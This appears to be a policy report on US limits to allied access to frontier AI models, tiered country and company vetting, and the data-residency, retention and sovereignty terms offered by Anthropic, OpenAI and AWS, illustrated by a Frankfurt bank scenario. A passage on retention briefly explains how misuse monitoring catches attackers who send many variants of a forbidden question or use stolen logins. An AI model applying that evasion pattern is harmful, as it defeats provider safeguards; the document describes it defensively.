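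The criteria for choosing countries also matter. The Framework put Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in Tier 2, although they are some of Washington's keenest allies. CSIS suspects that officials also wanted countries whose export controls and enforcement closely matched those of the United States. That criterion makes sense for chips, which can be smuggled, but less so for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests. A country's willingness to investigate hackers and report misuse would probably be a better test for access to models.

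A list of approved companies is more precise than a country tier, and US officials seem to prefer it. They refused to exempt Britain, but two weeks after the ban began they let foreign staff at approved American companies use Mythos 5. But someone has to vet every company. SK Telecom, the Korean company whose access to Mythos alarmed the White House, shows why Washington would want to vet companies even in allied countries. South Korea was in Tier 1, so a tier based only on countries would have given the company access automatically.

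Checking individuals, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for some cyber users, catches problems that checking countries or companies misses, but no government could do it for an ally's whole population. Combining the three methods would be more practical. Countries could qualify for a simpler process, their companies could apply through it, and each company could be responsible for its own staff. Washington could still reject a particular company without disqualifying its country.

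### Publishing the criteria

The Framework listed the countries and the percentages, and was open for comment for four months. But it didn't fully explain how the countries were chosen, so CSIS had to guess. Applicants to the AI Exports Program know what to submit but not how officials will weigh it.

Diplomats may prefer a private list because a public one offends the countries left out, as the Commission's complaint about "second-tier status" shows. Companies in those countries would still find out soon, when developers turned them away. If Washington published the criteria, Poland could at least see whether it needed stricter export enforcement, better security or something else. Officials could still keep secret the intelligence they use to judge particular companies.

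### Passing on access and findings

A country tier would also need rules on what partners may share. For chips, the November rule requires suppliers to warn buyers that a later change of use may need approval. It also treats a data centre's failure to identify its customers as a warning sign. A partner using a restricted model could have similar duties to check its contractors and subsidiaries.

Partners may need to share what the model finds more widely than access to the model itself. If a French agency used Mythos to discover a flaw in hospital software, it would want to warn every country that used the software. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the Framework's Tier 1, and only three are in the G7. Terms that treated every output as restricted could stop France from telling Portugal about a flaw in a Portuguese hospital. Restricting only the login and any working attack code would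 be safer, because partners could then share the flaw and the fix with whoever needs them.

The tier would also have to cover model weights, since an ally that insists on processing data at home may need a copy of the model there. Governments that agree on remote use could still disagree about whether to allow such copies. The reports from Evian don't show that anyone had discussed this.

### Notice and appeal

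Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June, while the November chip rule gives data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department can evidently give notice when it wants to, and it is strange that a hospital in an allied country got less time than a data centre serving Chinese customers.

A tier could promise 90 days' notice of any policy change, with immediate suspension only when there is evidence that a particular partner has misused or leaked its access. That exception wouldn't cover a serious flaw in the model's own safeguards, which might need a faster response. But such a flaw would also be dangerous when Americans use the model, so it isn't a good reason to cut off only foreign users.

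Appeals are harder because a decision can hurt both a country and its companies. Under the Framework, a company in a Tier 2 country could apply for its own approval to import chips beyond the country's cap, and four US departments would review the application. In June, allies had to lobby the White House. If access depended on a country's status, a Danish hospital could lose access to its model because of something a Danish telecom company did, and would have to rely on the Danish government to complain. The US government is unlikely to let an outside body overrule it on national security. But it could give written reasons for each withdrawal and have a second department review it, which it did not do with the June letter.

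### Whether a tier would help

CEPA argues for a tier because it considers the alternatives weak. Chip controls have done less than Washington hoped, because China has found other ways to get computing power and train capable models. A complete ban on foreign access is hard to enforce, and China has reportedly got access to Mythos anyway. CEPA concludes that working with allies "may be the only realistic solution". The argument is persuasive on enforcement, since allied governments can investigate companies and people that American officials can't easily reach, but it is less clear that they would need a formal tier to do so.

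CEPA mainly objects that access would become a privilege Washington could grant or revoke at will, with allies competing for places. It also thinks restrictions encourage both allies and rivals to develop their own AI. Shortly before the ban, European leaders had announced a plan to reduce their dependence on American technology, and the ban strengthened their case.

The first objection applies almost as well to having no tier. Washington has shown that it can remove access overnight, so a tier with published criteria and a notice period would make allies somewhat safer than they are now, while a tier without those protections would mostly formalise their dependence. The second objection is stronger over the long run. Even a well-designed tier would leave the final decision in Washington, so European governments would still have a reason to pay for alternatives. However, The Straits Times'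 *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* notes that critics think Europe is years behind.

A tier would also put the countries left out of it at a new disadvantage. In 2025 the Commission opposed a system that put some EU members below others, and a G7-only tier would put 24 members below the other three. Those 24 countries probably gained more from the general release of Fable 5 on 1 July than they would have from any version of the plan discussed at Evian.

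## What data-residency conditions require and how they are met

A hospital or bank approved to use a frontier model may still have to turn it down if its own rules require data to stay in the country. Whether a service satisfies those rules depends on what counts as data. Sending a file to a model creates several copies, and most residency promises cover only some of them. The copies last for different lengths of time and may end up in different countries.

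### What a residency promise covers

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes where prompts, outputs and conversation history are stored from where Claude processes requests. A provider can promise local storage without promising local inference. The table breaks data residency down further, based on the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI offer businesses.

| Part | What it contains | Does a residency promise usually cover it? |
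|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and files | Conversations, uploads and results that the customer can return to | Yes |
| Inference | The prompt and answer while the model works on them | Only in some regions |
| Temporary copies | Caches and working files that last minutes or hours | Reliably only where inference is local too |
| Misuse-monitoring logs | Prompts and answers that the provider keeps to look for abuse | It varies, and separate retention terms decide whether the logs exist |
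| Staff access | Who can read the logs | No, this has separate terms |
| Encryption keys | The codes that unlock stored copies | No, control of the keys is an optional extra |
| Account and usage data | User profiles, billing, usage statistics | No |
| Model weights | The provider's model | No, but local inference needs a local copy |

OpenAI lets API customers store content in ten regions: the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It promises to run inference in the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or, for a few older models, the Emirates. Otherwise, it may process content abroad and store it there temporarily. A London hospital that picks the UK region therefore gets storage in the UK, but OpenAI may process its patients' records in another country. The Europe region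 also includes Switzerland, so it may not satisfy a customer required to keep data within the EU.

OpenAI keeps some temporary data even when a customer has zero data retention, its promise not to keep prompts or answers after a request. For example, when a customer sends the same long document repeatedly, the system saves the model's intermediate calculations in a prompt cache to avoid redoing them. OpenAI encrypts this cache and keeps it for up to 24 hours on the machine that did the calculations. Some features don't support zero data retention. Files uploaded through OpenAI's file service, for instance, normally stay there until someone deletes them.

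OpenAI's data-residency promise also excludes "system data", which includes billing records, usage statistics and the templates customers write to get answers in a fixed format. Most customers won't mind, although the field names in a bank's template could reveal something about its systems. If the model calls another company's tool, that company's policies apply to the data it receives.

Customers can encrypt stored content with keys they manage themselves. This protects the stored copies, but ordinary inference requires unencrypted text, so controlling the keys doesn't determine where the model may process it.

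### Who sets the conditions

A customer's country may restrict where data can go. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends keeping requests within one geography for customers subject to rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This is cautious, since the GDPR allows personal data to be sent abroad under certain safeguards. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) includes one of these, the EU's standard contractual clauses. European companies can therefore often send data to the United States lawfully, though their regulators, clients or own security teams may still object. A bank's source code may contain no personal data, in which case its reasons for keeping the code in the country have more to do with secrecy than privacy.

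The exporting country is instead concerned about the model itself. In June 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a deal to supply the United Arab Emirates with advanced chips. He recommended that companies train all frontier models in the United States and wrote that the weights "must remain physically and legally under U.S. control" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He considered weights the most sensitive part of an AI system and the easiest to turn into a weapon. He also wanted to stop partner countries from becoming independent centres of frontier development.

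It isn't clear what "physically" means in Moolenaar's letter. If it means on American soil, no European data centre could run an American frontier model, and European customers would have to send their prompts to the US. If it means in a secure building run by an American company, Amazon could still run Claude in Stockholm. The looser reading fits the rest of the letter better, because Moolenaar would let each large US cloud company keep up to 49% of its advanced computing power overseas and wanted strict security at data centres there. Under either reading, a German company couldn't keep the weights on its own machines. The letter is a recommendation without legal force, and the Commerce Department's control on exporting weights ended with the AI Diffusion Framework.

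Providers' third concern is misuse. Anthropic wants to keep a record of what customers do with its strongest models, wherever those customers are. This can conflict with a customer's rules even when the model runs in the right country, because the customer may not be allowed to let anyone else keep the data.

No known published US or G7 text makes access to a model depend on where a partner keeps its data. The G7 leaders published no terms for their "trusted partners" idea, and the storage and logging rules that Axios reported for the unpublished US framework concern the developer's model, not customers' prompts. Anthropic has a documented condition on retention for its restricted models, and OpenAI has one for some customers who want zero retention. Neither requires the customer to keep data in a particular country. But a customer can use a restricted model only where the provider runs it,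 which in practice has much the same effect as a residency condition.

### Regions and surcharges

Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two inference options for customers who buy directly from the company: the United States or "global", which means anywhere with spare capacity. In both cases, Anthropic stores the data in the United States. A European customer who wants European processing has to buy Claude through a cloud company.

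| Service | Where inference can run | Surcharge for choosing a place | What the provider keeps by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | The United States or anywhere | 10% for US only | Fable and Mythos traffic for at least 30 days |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One region, or anywhere within an area such as the EU, depending on the model | 10% for a single region | All Fable traffic for up to 30 days, inside AWS |
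| Claude on Google Cloud | Europe, Asia-Pacific, the United States | Google sets its own prices for the version it runs | Fable traffic for 30 days, inside Google Cloud |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | The United States, with Europe "coming soon" | 10% for US only, on Azure-hosted models | Fable traffic for at least 30 days |
| OpenAI's own API | The United States, Europe and, for a few models, the Emirates | 10% for models released since 5 March 2026 | Monitoring logs for up to 30 days |

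The regions in the table are those Anthropic advertises for Claude as a whole, and individual models may run in fewer places. Anthropic's page is also inconsistent about Microsoft, since it marks Europe as "coming soon" in one place and describes a choice of European countries as already available in another. A customer with a legal duty to keep data in Europe should get written confirmation of where the particular model runs.

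The surcharge is small next to these limits. Suppose a bank wants OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to read 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) of source code once. This costs $1,250 at the standard rate in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* and $1,375 at the rate in *Daybreak Red*, AWS's page for the same model on Amazon's cloud. The extra $125 would deter few banks from a useful security scan, but some would reject the scan because Amazon runs the model only in Ohio.

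### How long providers keep prompts

Anthropic has special rules for its Mythos and Fable models, which it calls "Covered Models." According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company or its cloud partner keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or legal duty requires keeping them. A business that had zero retention must give it up when using these models, unless it qualifies for an exception, but can keep it for older Claude models.

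Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each might look harmless alone. Similarly, if a thief uses a stolen company login, the thief's requests may stand out only when compared with the real employee's.

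This is a good argument for keeping a record, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic has to hold it. Customers in banking and healthcare objected to retention, and Anthropic has since made concessions on who holds the record and who may read it.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Eligible customers can also use their own encryption keys. If a customer leaves, the standard contract requires Anthropic to delete the customer's data within 30 days, except data it needs to combat harmful use.

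Amazon's arrangements have changed since June. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let Amazon send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, whose staff could review them. With earlier Claude models this data had stayed inside AWS, and AWS warned customers at launch that opting in would send it outside the AWS security boundary. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described a system in which AWS keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days in the region that handled the request, AWS staff do any human review, and Anthropic doesn't receive the content. This is a big improvement for a European bank, but the bank still has to accept that someone outside it may read its prompts.

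AWS also prevents customers from accidentally using Fable. If a bank has set its account to zero retention, Fable requests return an error until the bank changes the setting or gets an exemption. The setting applies separately in each region, so allowing retention in Stockholm doesn't allow it in Virginia.

OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default but still offers zero retention to approved customers, including for frontier models. To use a region outside the United States, a customer generally needs approval for zero retention or for a similar arrangement that leaves customer content out of the logs. In Europe, OpenAI also accepts two alternatives that involve keeping some content. In one, OpenAI stores encrypted content and excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. In the other, staff may review content that automated systems flag.

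OpenAI can move a customer from zero retention to either alternative for a particular model if it gives written notice first. Its published terms specify only that this notice will come "in advance", so a bank that chose OpenAI for zero retention should find out how much notice it would get. OpenAI can also keep images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the customer's settings.

### Letting the customer hold the logs

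Anthropic and OpenAI are introducing systems that monitor for misuse while the customer holds the record. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, soon afterwards and planned to make it broadly available in the autumn.

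According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

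OpenAI's system also leaves the content with the customer, or stores it at OpenAI under keys that only the customer has. The main difference is that after a warning, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the prompts, and uses this to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can choose to share the evidence. This protects the content well, but OpenAI could have to judge a security team's work from little more than a category and a severity level.

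With both systems, the provider's software still reads the content, so where that software runs matters for data residency. Anthropic tells customers to expect charges for data "egress", meaning data leaving their cloud storage, which suggests that the analysis may happen elsewhere. A bank that stores its logs in Frankfurt should ask whether they are also analysed there.

Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in this offer, but no Mythos model.

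### Where the restricted models run

The restricted cyber models run in fewer places than their general counterparts. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* lists only one region, Northern Virginia, and no option to route requests within Europe. Fable 5 launched in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and AWS offers European routing for it. GPT-5.6 Cyber is available on AWS only in Ohio. OpenAI's list of models eligible for data residency on its own service includes GPT-6 Astra but neither GPT-5.6 Cyber nor GPT-6 Cyber.

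Fear that someone will steal the weights seems a weak explanation for keeping Mythos 5 out of Europe. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so the data centre in Stockholm presumably already holds most or all of what a thief would want. More likely, Anthropic has too few approved users to justify another region, or finds it easier to supervise them in one place. If so, European regulators and banks might be able to get a European Mythos service by asking for one together.

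Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on whether users of restricted models must allow their prompts to be retained. Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to Mythos by default. OpenAI treats retention separately from approval, so joining its Daybreak programme does not change whether a customer has zero retention. However, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* states that API customers with zero retention generally also need Private Safety Processing, which requires them to set up storage they control, so the prompts are still kept for monitoring, but by the customer.

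### A Frankfurt bank scans its source code

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has permission to use Mythos 5 and wants the model to look for vulnerabilities in the bank's payment software. The original code stays on the bank's servers. The table shows where copies of the code would go under four arrangements, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Copy | Mythos 5, Anthropic's default service | Mythos 5 on Bedrock, one region | Fable 5 on Bedrock, EU routing | Mythos 5 in Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, if offered |
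|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code during inference | Anywhere with capacity | Northern Virginia | An EU region | Brandenburg |
| Prompt cache, if used | Presumably where inference ran | Northern Virginia | An EU region | Brandenburg |
| Monitoring log | At least 30 days with Anthropic, presumably in the US | Unclear | Up to 30 days with AWS, where inference ran | Brandenburg, if AWS keeps one |
| People who may read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Unclear | AWS staff | EU-based AWS staff, if Anthropic requires review |
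| Model weights | Wherever Anthropic runs the model | Northern Virginia | EU regions that run Fable | Brandenburg |

With Anthropic's default service, the bank's software sends the code to Anthropic, which may run the model in any country where it has capacity. The answer comes back to Frankfurt, and Anthropic keeps a copy of both the code and the answer for 30 days. The answer is probably more dangerous than the code, because it may list unfixed flaws in a live payment system. The code may also contain passwords, or test files with real customers' names, to which the GDPR would apply. The bank should remove these before sending the code.

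Paying Anthropic for US-only inference would not keep a bank's code in Germany. Neither would Bedrock's single-region option for Mythos 5, since the only region is in Virginia. It is also unclear what data Amazon would keep there. Under the instructions on the Mythos 5 page, customers agree to share data with Anthropic, but AWS describes that setting as obsolete on its newer retention page and says no sharing takes place. Anthropic currently admits Bedrock customers to its cyber access programme only if they are exempt from retention, but the published exemption covers only Fable. The bank would need written answers from both companies on these points.

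If the bank accepts Fable 5 instead, it can keep inference and logs in the EU. AWS chooses the region for each request, so copies may be stored in Stockholm or another European city, which would satisfy an EU-wide rule but not a Germany-only one. Fable's safeguards would also block some of the capability the bank wanted. If the bank qualifies for Anthropic's temporary exemption, AWS won't keep the log. Once the bank has access to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it could hold the log in its own Frankfurt storage.

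A locally operated cloud would meet more of the bank's conditions. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first region in Brandenburg. heise online's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* reports that its operating staff are all based in the EU and that it has its own corporate structure under German law. cloudonaut's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* found that it has separate systems for logins and internet addresses, but notes that AWS, not an outside company, runs it. Because AWS is American-owned, keeping the data in Europe does not settle whether US law can reach it.

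AWS offers Bedrock in the Sovereign Cloud but lists Mythos 5 only in Northern Virginia. If Anthropic agreed to add Mythos 5 there, every copy of the code outside the bank could stay in Brandenburg, along with a copy of the weights. Amazon promises that its operators in Brandenburg can't see prompts or answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes exceptions to that promise for certain models, and for Fable 5 it allows AWS staff to review flagged traffic. The bank should ask whether the same exception would apply to Mythos 5 in Brandenburg.

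For now, the documented services don't let the bank both use Mythos 5 and keep its code in Europe. But payment software usually includes a lot of open-source code, which anyone can already read, so the bank could send that code to Mythos 5 in Virginia and use Fable 5 in Europe for the code it wrote itself. The main thing left to protect in Virginia would be the list of flaws, and the bank would have to decide whether to accept having a copy in the United States while it made repairs.

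## What data residency protects and what it leaves exposed

A residency rule is usually meant to prevent some further harm. The Frankfurt bank or its regulator may fear that a foreign court will demand the bank's data, that someone will steal it, that a disaster will stop the service, or that a foreign government will order the provider to cut the bank off. Keeping every copy in Germany reduces some of these risks much more than others.

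### Foreign legal demands

The CLOUD Act, a US law of March 2018, lets American authorities demand data that companies under US jurisdiction control, even if it is stored abroad. The law ended a long dispute in which Microsoft had refused to hand over emails it kept in Ireland. A University of Cologne opinion for the German interior ministry, cited in digital-magazin.de's *Cloud*, concluded that the Act also reaches data in EU data centres.

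A French Senate committee questioned Microsoft France on 10 June 2025 (the date in the Sénat's *Convocation*, 2025; press reports differ) about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the body that buys for French schools, town halls and local administrations (heise online, *Not sovereign*). The committee asked Anton Carniaux, the company's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit agreement. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Microsoft had been guaranteeing EU residency in its contracts since that January, but this did not allow Carniaux to give the guarantee the committee asked for.

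Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, argued the other side before a National Assembly inquiry in May 2026, also under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records her saying that the Act doesn't allow bulk access, and that to get the content of a customer's files, investigators need a judge's approval and probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a specific, serious crime. She said Microsoft challenges requests that are vague, excessive or in conflict with another country's law, and has never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. She also pointed out that the EU has a similar law. The EU adopted its e-evidence regulation in 2023, but it has applied only since August 2026. It lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

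Both witnesses can be right, because the French government cannot veto a US warrant, but Microsoft's record suggests that such warrants rarely, if ever, reach French public bodies. A defence ministry might reasonably refuse a risk that a town hall can probably accept.

With AI services, retention affects this risk more than location does, because a provider can't hand over a prompt it has deleted. If AWS keeps a bank's Fable traffic in Stockholm for 30 days, US authorities could use a warrant to obtain it during that time. AWS would have much less to hand over for a customer with zero retention in Virginia.

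### EU limits on sending data to the United States

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that one way to make a transfer lawful is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The US has had three such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

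The third, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and is still in force. More than 3,700 organisations take part (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Philippe Latombe, the French MP who chaired the hearing at which de Bilbao testified, asked the EU's General Court to annul it and lost in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month, and it had not ruled by 19 November 2026. Nash (2025, *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*) considered the framework politically fragile even after Latombe lost.

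A second threat came from the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and the European Commission's decision had relied on the agency's independence. On 31 July 2026 the EU's data protection regulators asked the European Commission to look into this (Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* describes their letter). Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose cases brought down the first two arrangements, has said his team is drafting a challenge to the third. Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe.

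If the framework fell, companies could still use standard contractual clauses, but a win for Latombe could put those in doubt too. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the FTC ruling doesn't affect the clauses, which seems right, but Latombe's case is about bulk collection by US intelligence agencies and the independence of the US court that hears Europeans' complaints. When the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield on similar grounds, it also told companies using the clauses to check whether the destination country's laws undermined them.

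Companies that already process personal data in Europe would have much less to change after such a ruling. This is probably the clearest legal benefit of residency, though residency wouldn't exempt the data from the CLOUD Act.

### Theft and spying

Data residency does little to stop an attacker who breaks in over the internet. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April used a contractor's access and a guessed web address, which would have worked just as well on a server in Frankfurt. The operator's security matters far more than the server's location, and a residency rule can weaken that security if the only local operator has poor defenses.

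Location matters more when the spy is a government. A state can tap the cables of companies on its territory, enter their buildings or order them to cooperate in secret. This is a good reason to keep sensitive data out of certain countries, but a bank can get much of the benefit by excluding those countries, without requiring everything to stay in Germany.

Lists of unfixed flaws need particular care because some governments want to see them first. China has required companies to report vulnerabilities to the state since 2021. According to Mondaq's *Cloud computing, AI and EU cloud control*, the EU's proposed cloud law would exclude a provider from even its lowest level if foreign law requires the provider to report flaws to a foreign authority before they become public.

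### Loss of service in a crisis

Residency rules can also do harm, as they did in the United Arab Emirates in 2026. According to *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the region and caused severe outages in banking, payments and business services. Amazon offers backup across borders, but the Emirates' residency rules limited its use. CNAS doesn't estimate how many affected customers would have had a copy abroad without those rules.

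CNAS also cites a March 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg run by the French company OVH, which destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere. The fire is a good argument for a second site but a weaker one against residency, because the second site could also have been in France, for example in Lyon. The problem is worst in small countries, where one attack or flood can reach every data centre. A rule that allows data to be stored anywhere in the EU is much safer in this respect than one that requires it to stay in Luxembourg.

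Ukraine took the opposite approach from the Emirates. De Bilbao told the inquiry that in 2022 Microsoft had warned the Ukrainian authorities that their computer systems might be destroyed, and had organised the transfer of data and critical services to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Other governments could prepare for the same threat by allowing encrypted backups in a few named countries, or by letting the residency rule be suspended in an emergency.

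Backup is simpler for inference than for stored records. A model can answer a new prompt without access to earlier ones, so if one data centre fails, the customer can send the next request to another that already has the weights. A Germany-only rule would stop the bank from using AWS's European routing for Fable 5 as a backup.

### What localisation costs

*The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), a study by Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, estimates that requiring localisation across the whole economy would reduce GDP by 1.1% in the EU and South Korea, and by 0.8% in Brazil and India. The researchers estimated how much data rules reduce productivity in data-intensive industries, then put the results into a model of the world economy. The GDP losses are therefore simulated rather than observed, and they depend heavily on the assumed effect on productivity.

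Leviathan Security Group's *Quantifying the Cost of Forced Localization* (2015) compared cloud prices between countries and found that companies in many of them would pay 30–60% more for computing if they couldn't buy it abroad.

Both studies are old, and cloud companies have since built data centres in many more places. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon typically charge 10% extra for choosing a location, which suggests that residency is now fairly cheap where a suitable data centre already exists. Elsewhere, someone has to build one, or the customer has to use a weaker model. The surcharge doesn't account for either, and for a security team that can't use Mythos 5 in Europe, the weaker model may be the biggest drawback of residency.

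### Whether Frankfurt would have kept Fable 5 running

Running Fable 5 in Frankfurt would almost certainly not have kept it available after the US directive of 12 June. Amazon had offered the model from a data centre in Stockholm since its launch on 9 June, but Anthropic still withdrew it from every customer three days later.

Moving the machines to Germany would not have changed the reasons for this. The Commerce Department's letter covered every destination, and most of the bank's German staff wherever the model ran. Anthropic and Amazon are American companies, so neither could safely have ignored the letter. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic's EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk* lists what a model in Frankfurt may still need from the United States, including software updates, safety systems, technical staff and the model's weights.

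Keeping Fable 5 running would have required someone outside American control to have a copy of the weights on machines that Anthropic couldn't switch off remotely. Running that copy might still have been illegal under US law, since American export rules can apply to controlled items after they leave the country. The US government couldn't easily have stopped a German operator that ignored the letter, but it could have punished the operator later by refusing it chips or future models.

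### Stronger arrangements

Several arrangements go further than residency. The table compares how they would deal with the four dangers if the developer is American.

| Arrangement | US legal demand for data | Theft or spying | Local disaster | US order to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency alone | Little help | Little help | Can make it worse | No help |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Protects stored copies | Protects stored copies | No help | No help |
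| Hardware that shields data in use | Protects prompts during inference too | Keeps out the operator's staff | No help | No help |
| Locally owned operator | Strong protection | Depends on the operator | Depends on the number of sites | Helps if the operator has the weights |
| Weights on the customer's site | Strong protection | Depends on the customer | Needs a second site | Works in practice, but may be illegal |
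| Weights in escrow | No help | Creates another copy to steal | May help if the developer fails | Helps only if the holder may release them |
| Open-weight model run by the customer | Strong protection | Depends on the customer | The customer can keep copies anywhere | Copies already downloaded keep working |

Customer-held encryption keys are the cheapest option. A provider that receives a warrant can hand over only encrypted records, but the customer also loses access to those records if it loses the keys. Providers object mainly because they can't check encrypted records for misuse, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI are building systems that monitor records the customer holds.

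Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data during inference, when encryption keys alone don't. The processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. Before releasing its key, the customer's software checks a signed message from the chip to confirm which program is running there. CNAS reports that at least two American cloud companies offered this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026. It warns that the extra cost may be too high for some countries, and suggests using money from the American AI Exports Program to pay for it in sensitive health, finance and defence work. The customer still has to trust the chip's designer, which is usually American. A provider may object that it can't detect misuse unless its monitoring software also runs inside the protected area.

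The same hardware could also protect the developer by hiding the weights from a foreign company that runs the machines. This might make Anthropic more willing to let a German operator host a model, but an export ban would still apply.

France has gone furthest with locally owned operators. Its SecNumCloud label for sensitive data effectively excludes American-owned companies, so Microsoft and Google supply technology to French companies instead. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software on machines physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. The defence company Thales controls S3NS, where Google has a non-voting observer's seat. S3NS got the label in December 2025 for its basic computing services, but not for ready-made applications such as office software.

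Such a company is harder for a US court to reach than Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon still owns. But the company depends on American software and would gradually become less secure without updates. It also needs a copy of any model it runs. A developer may not want to share customers and revenue with a local partner, and the US government may not want the weights under foreign control.

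Putting the weights on the customer's own site gives the customer the most control over a closed model. Google told the French inquiry that it already sells fully disconnected systems with AI, mainly to defence and financial customers, and Microsoft described something similar, so this is technically possible for at least some models. But the customer has to buy and run the hardware, and the developer can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic relies on these powers to justify offering Mythos at all, so it has good reason to refuse. The US government would probably object too, as John Moolenaar did in his 2025 letter.

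Escrow is a compromise in which a third party holds the weights and releases them only under agreed conditions, such as the developer going bankrupt. Companies often do this with the source code of business software. Escrow works much better for bankruptcy than for a government ban. If the holder were in the United States, sending the weights to Frankfurt would itself have been an export under the June letter. A Swiss holder could release them more easily, but the US government would probably object to the developer sending it a copy. The customer would also need enough hardware ready to run the model, which could cost far more than the escrow.

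Open-weight models avoid most of these negotiations, and a government can also inspect them. CNAS recommends that the United States offer them to countries that want local control, while selling closed frontier models to trusted markets. Customers who use open-weight models give up some performance and pay for their own computers. American developers lose revenue and control, and the US government may worry about releasing models with strong hacking skills to everyone. Future open-weight versions aren't guaranteed, since CNAS has reported that Beijing drafted export controls that might restrict Chinese releases.

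The best option depends on the risk. A hospital worried about US warrants could get most of what it needs from confidential computing and short retention. A hospital that can't tolerate suddenly losing access needs a model that nobody abroad can switch off, even if it is weaker.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the ban, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which addresses several of these dangers in public purchasing. It gives two main reasons for concern about foreign providers. Foreign laws can require them to hand over data, and decisions made abroad could interrupt their service. Three non-EU companies hold over 70% of Europe's cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and the Commission wants to raise it to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission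 wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) notes that the proposal's definition of cloud services includes remotely hosted AI systems as well as ordinary storage and computing. A ministry that uses Claude over the internet would therefore have to follow its rules.

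The proposal sets four levels of assurance, each adding to the one below. The requirements and percentages in the table come from Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The last column applies them to the June ban.

| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of public-sector uses | Protection against a ban like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
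| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with data and infrastructure there; the provider assesses itself | 70% | None |
| 2 | Independent audit, staff and support in the EU, safeguards against foreign access and disruption | 20% | Some, if the safeguards include a copy of the model that the developer can't switch off |
| 3 | EU citizens as staff, and no foreign control of the provider, with limited exceptions | 9% | Better, but the model may still be American |
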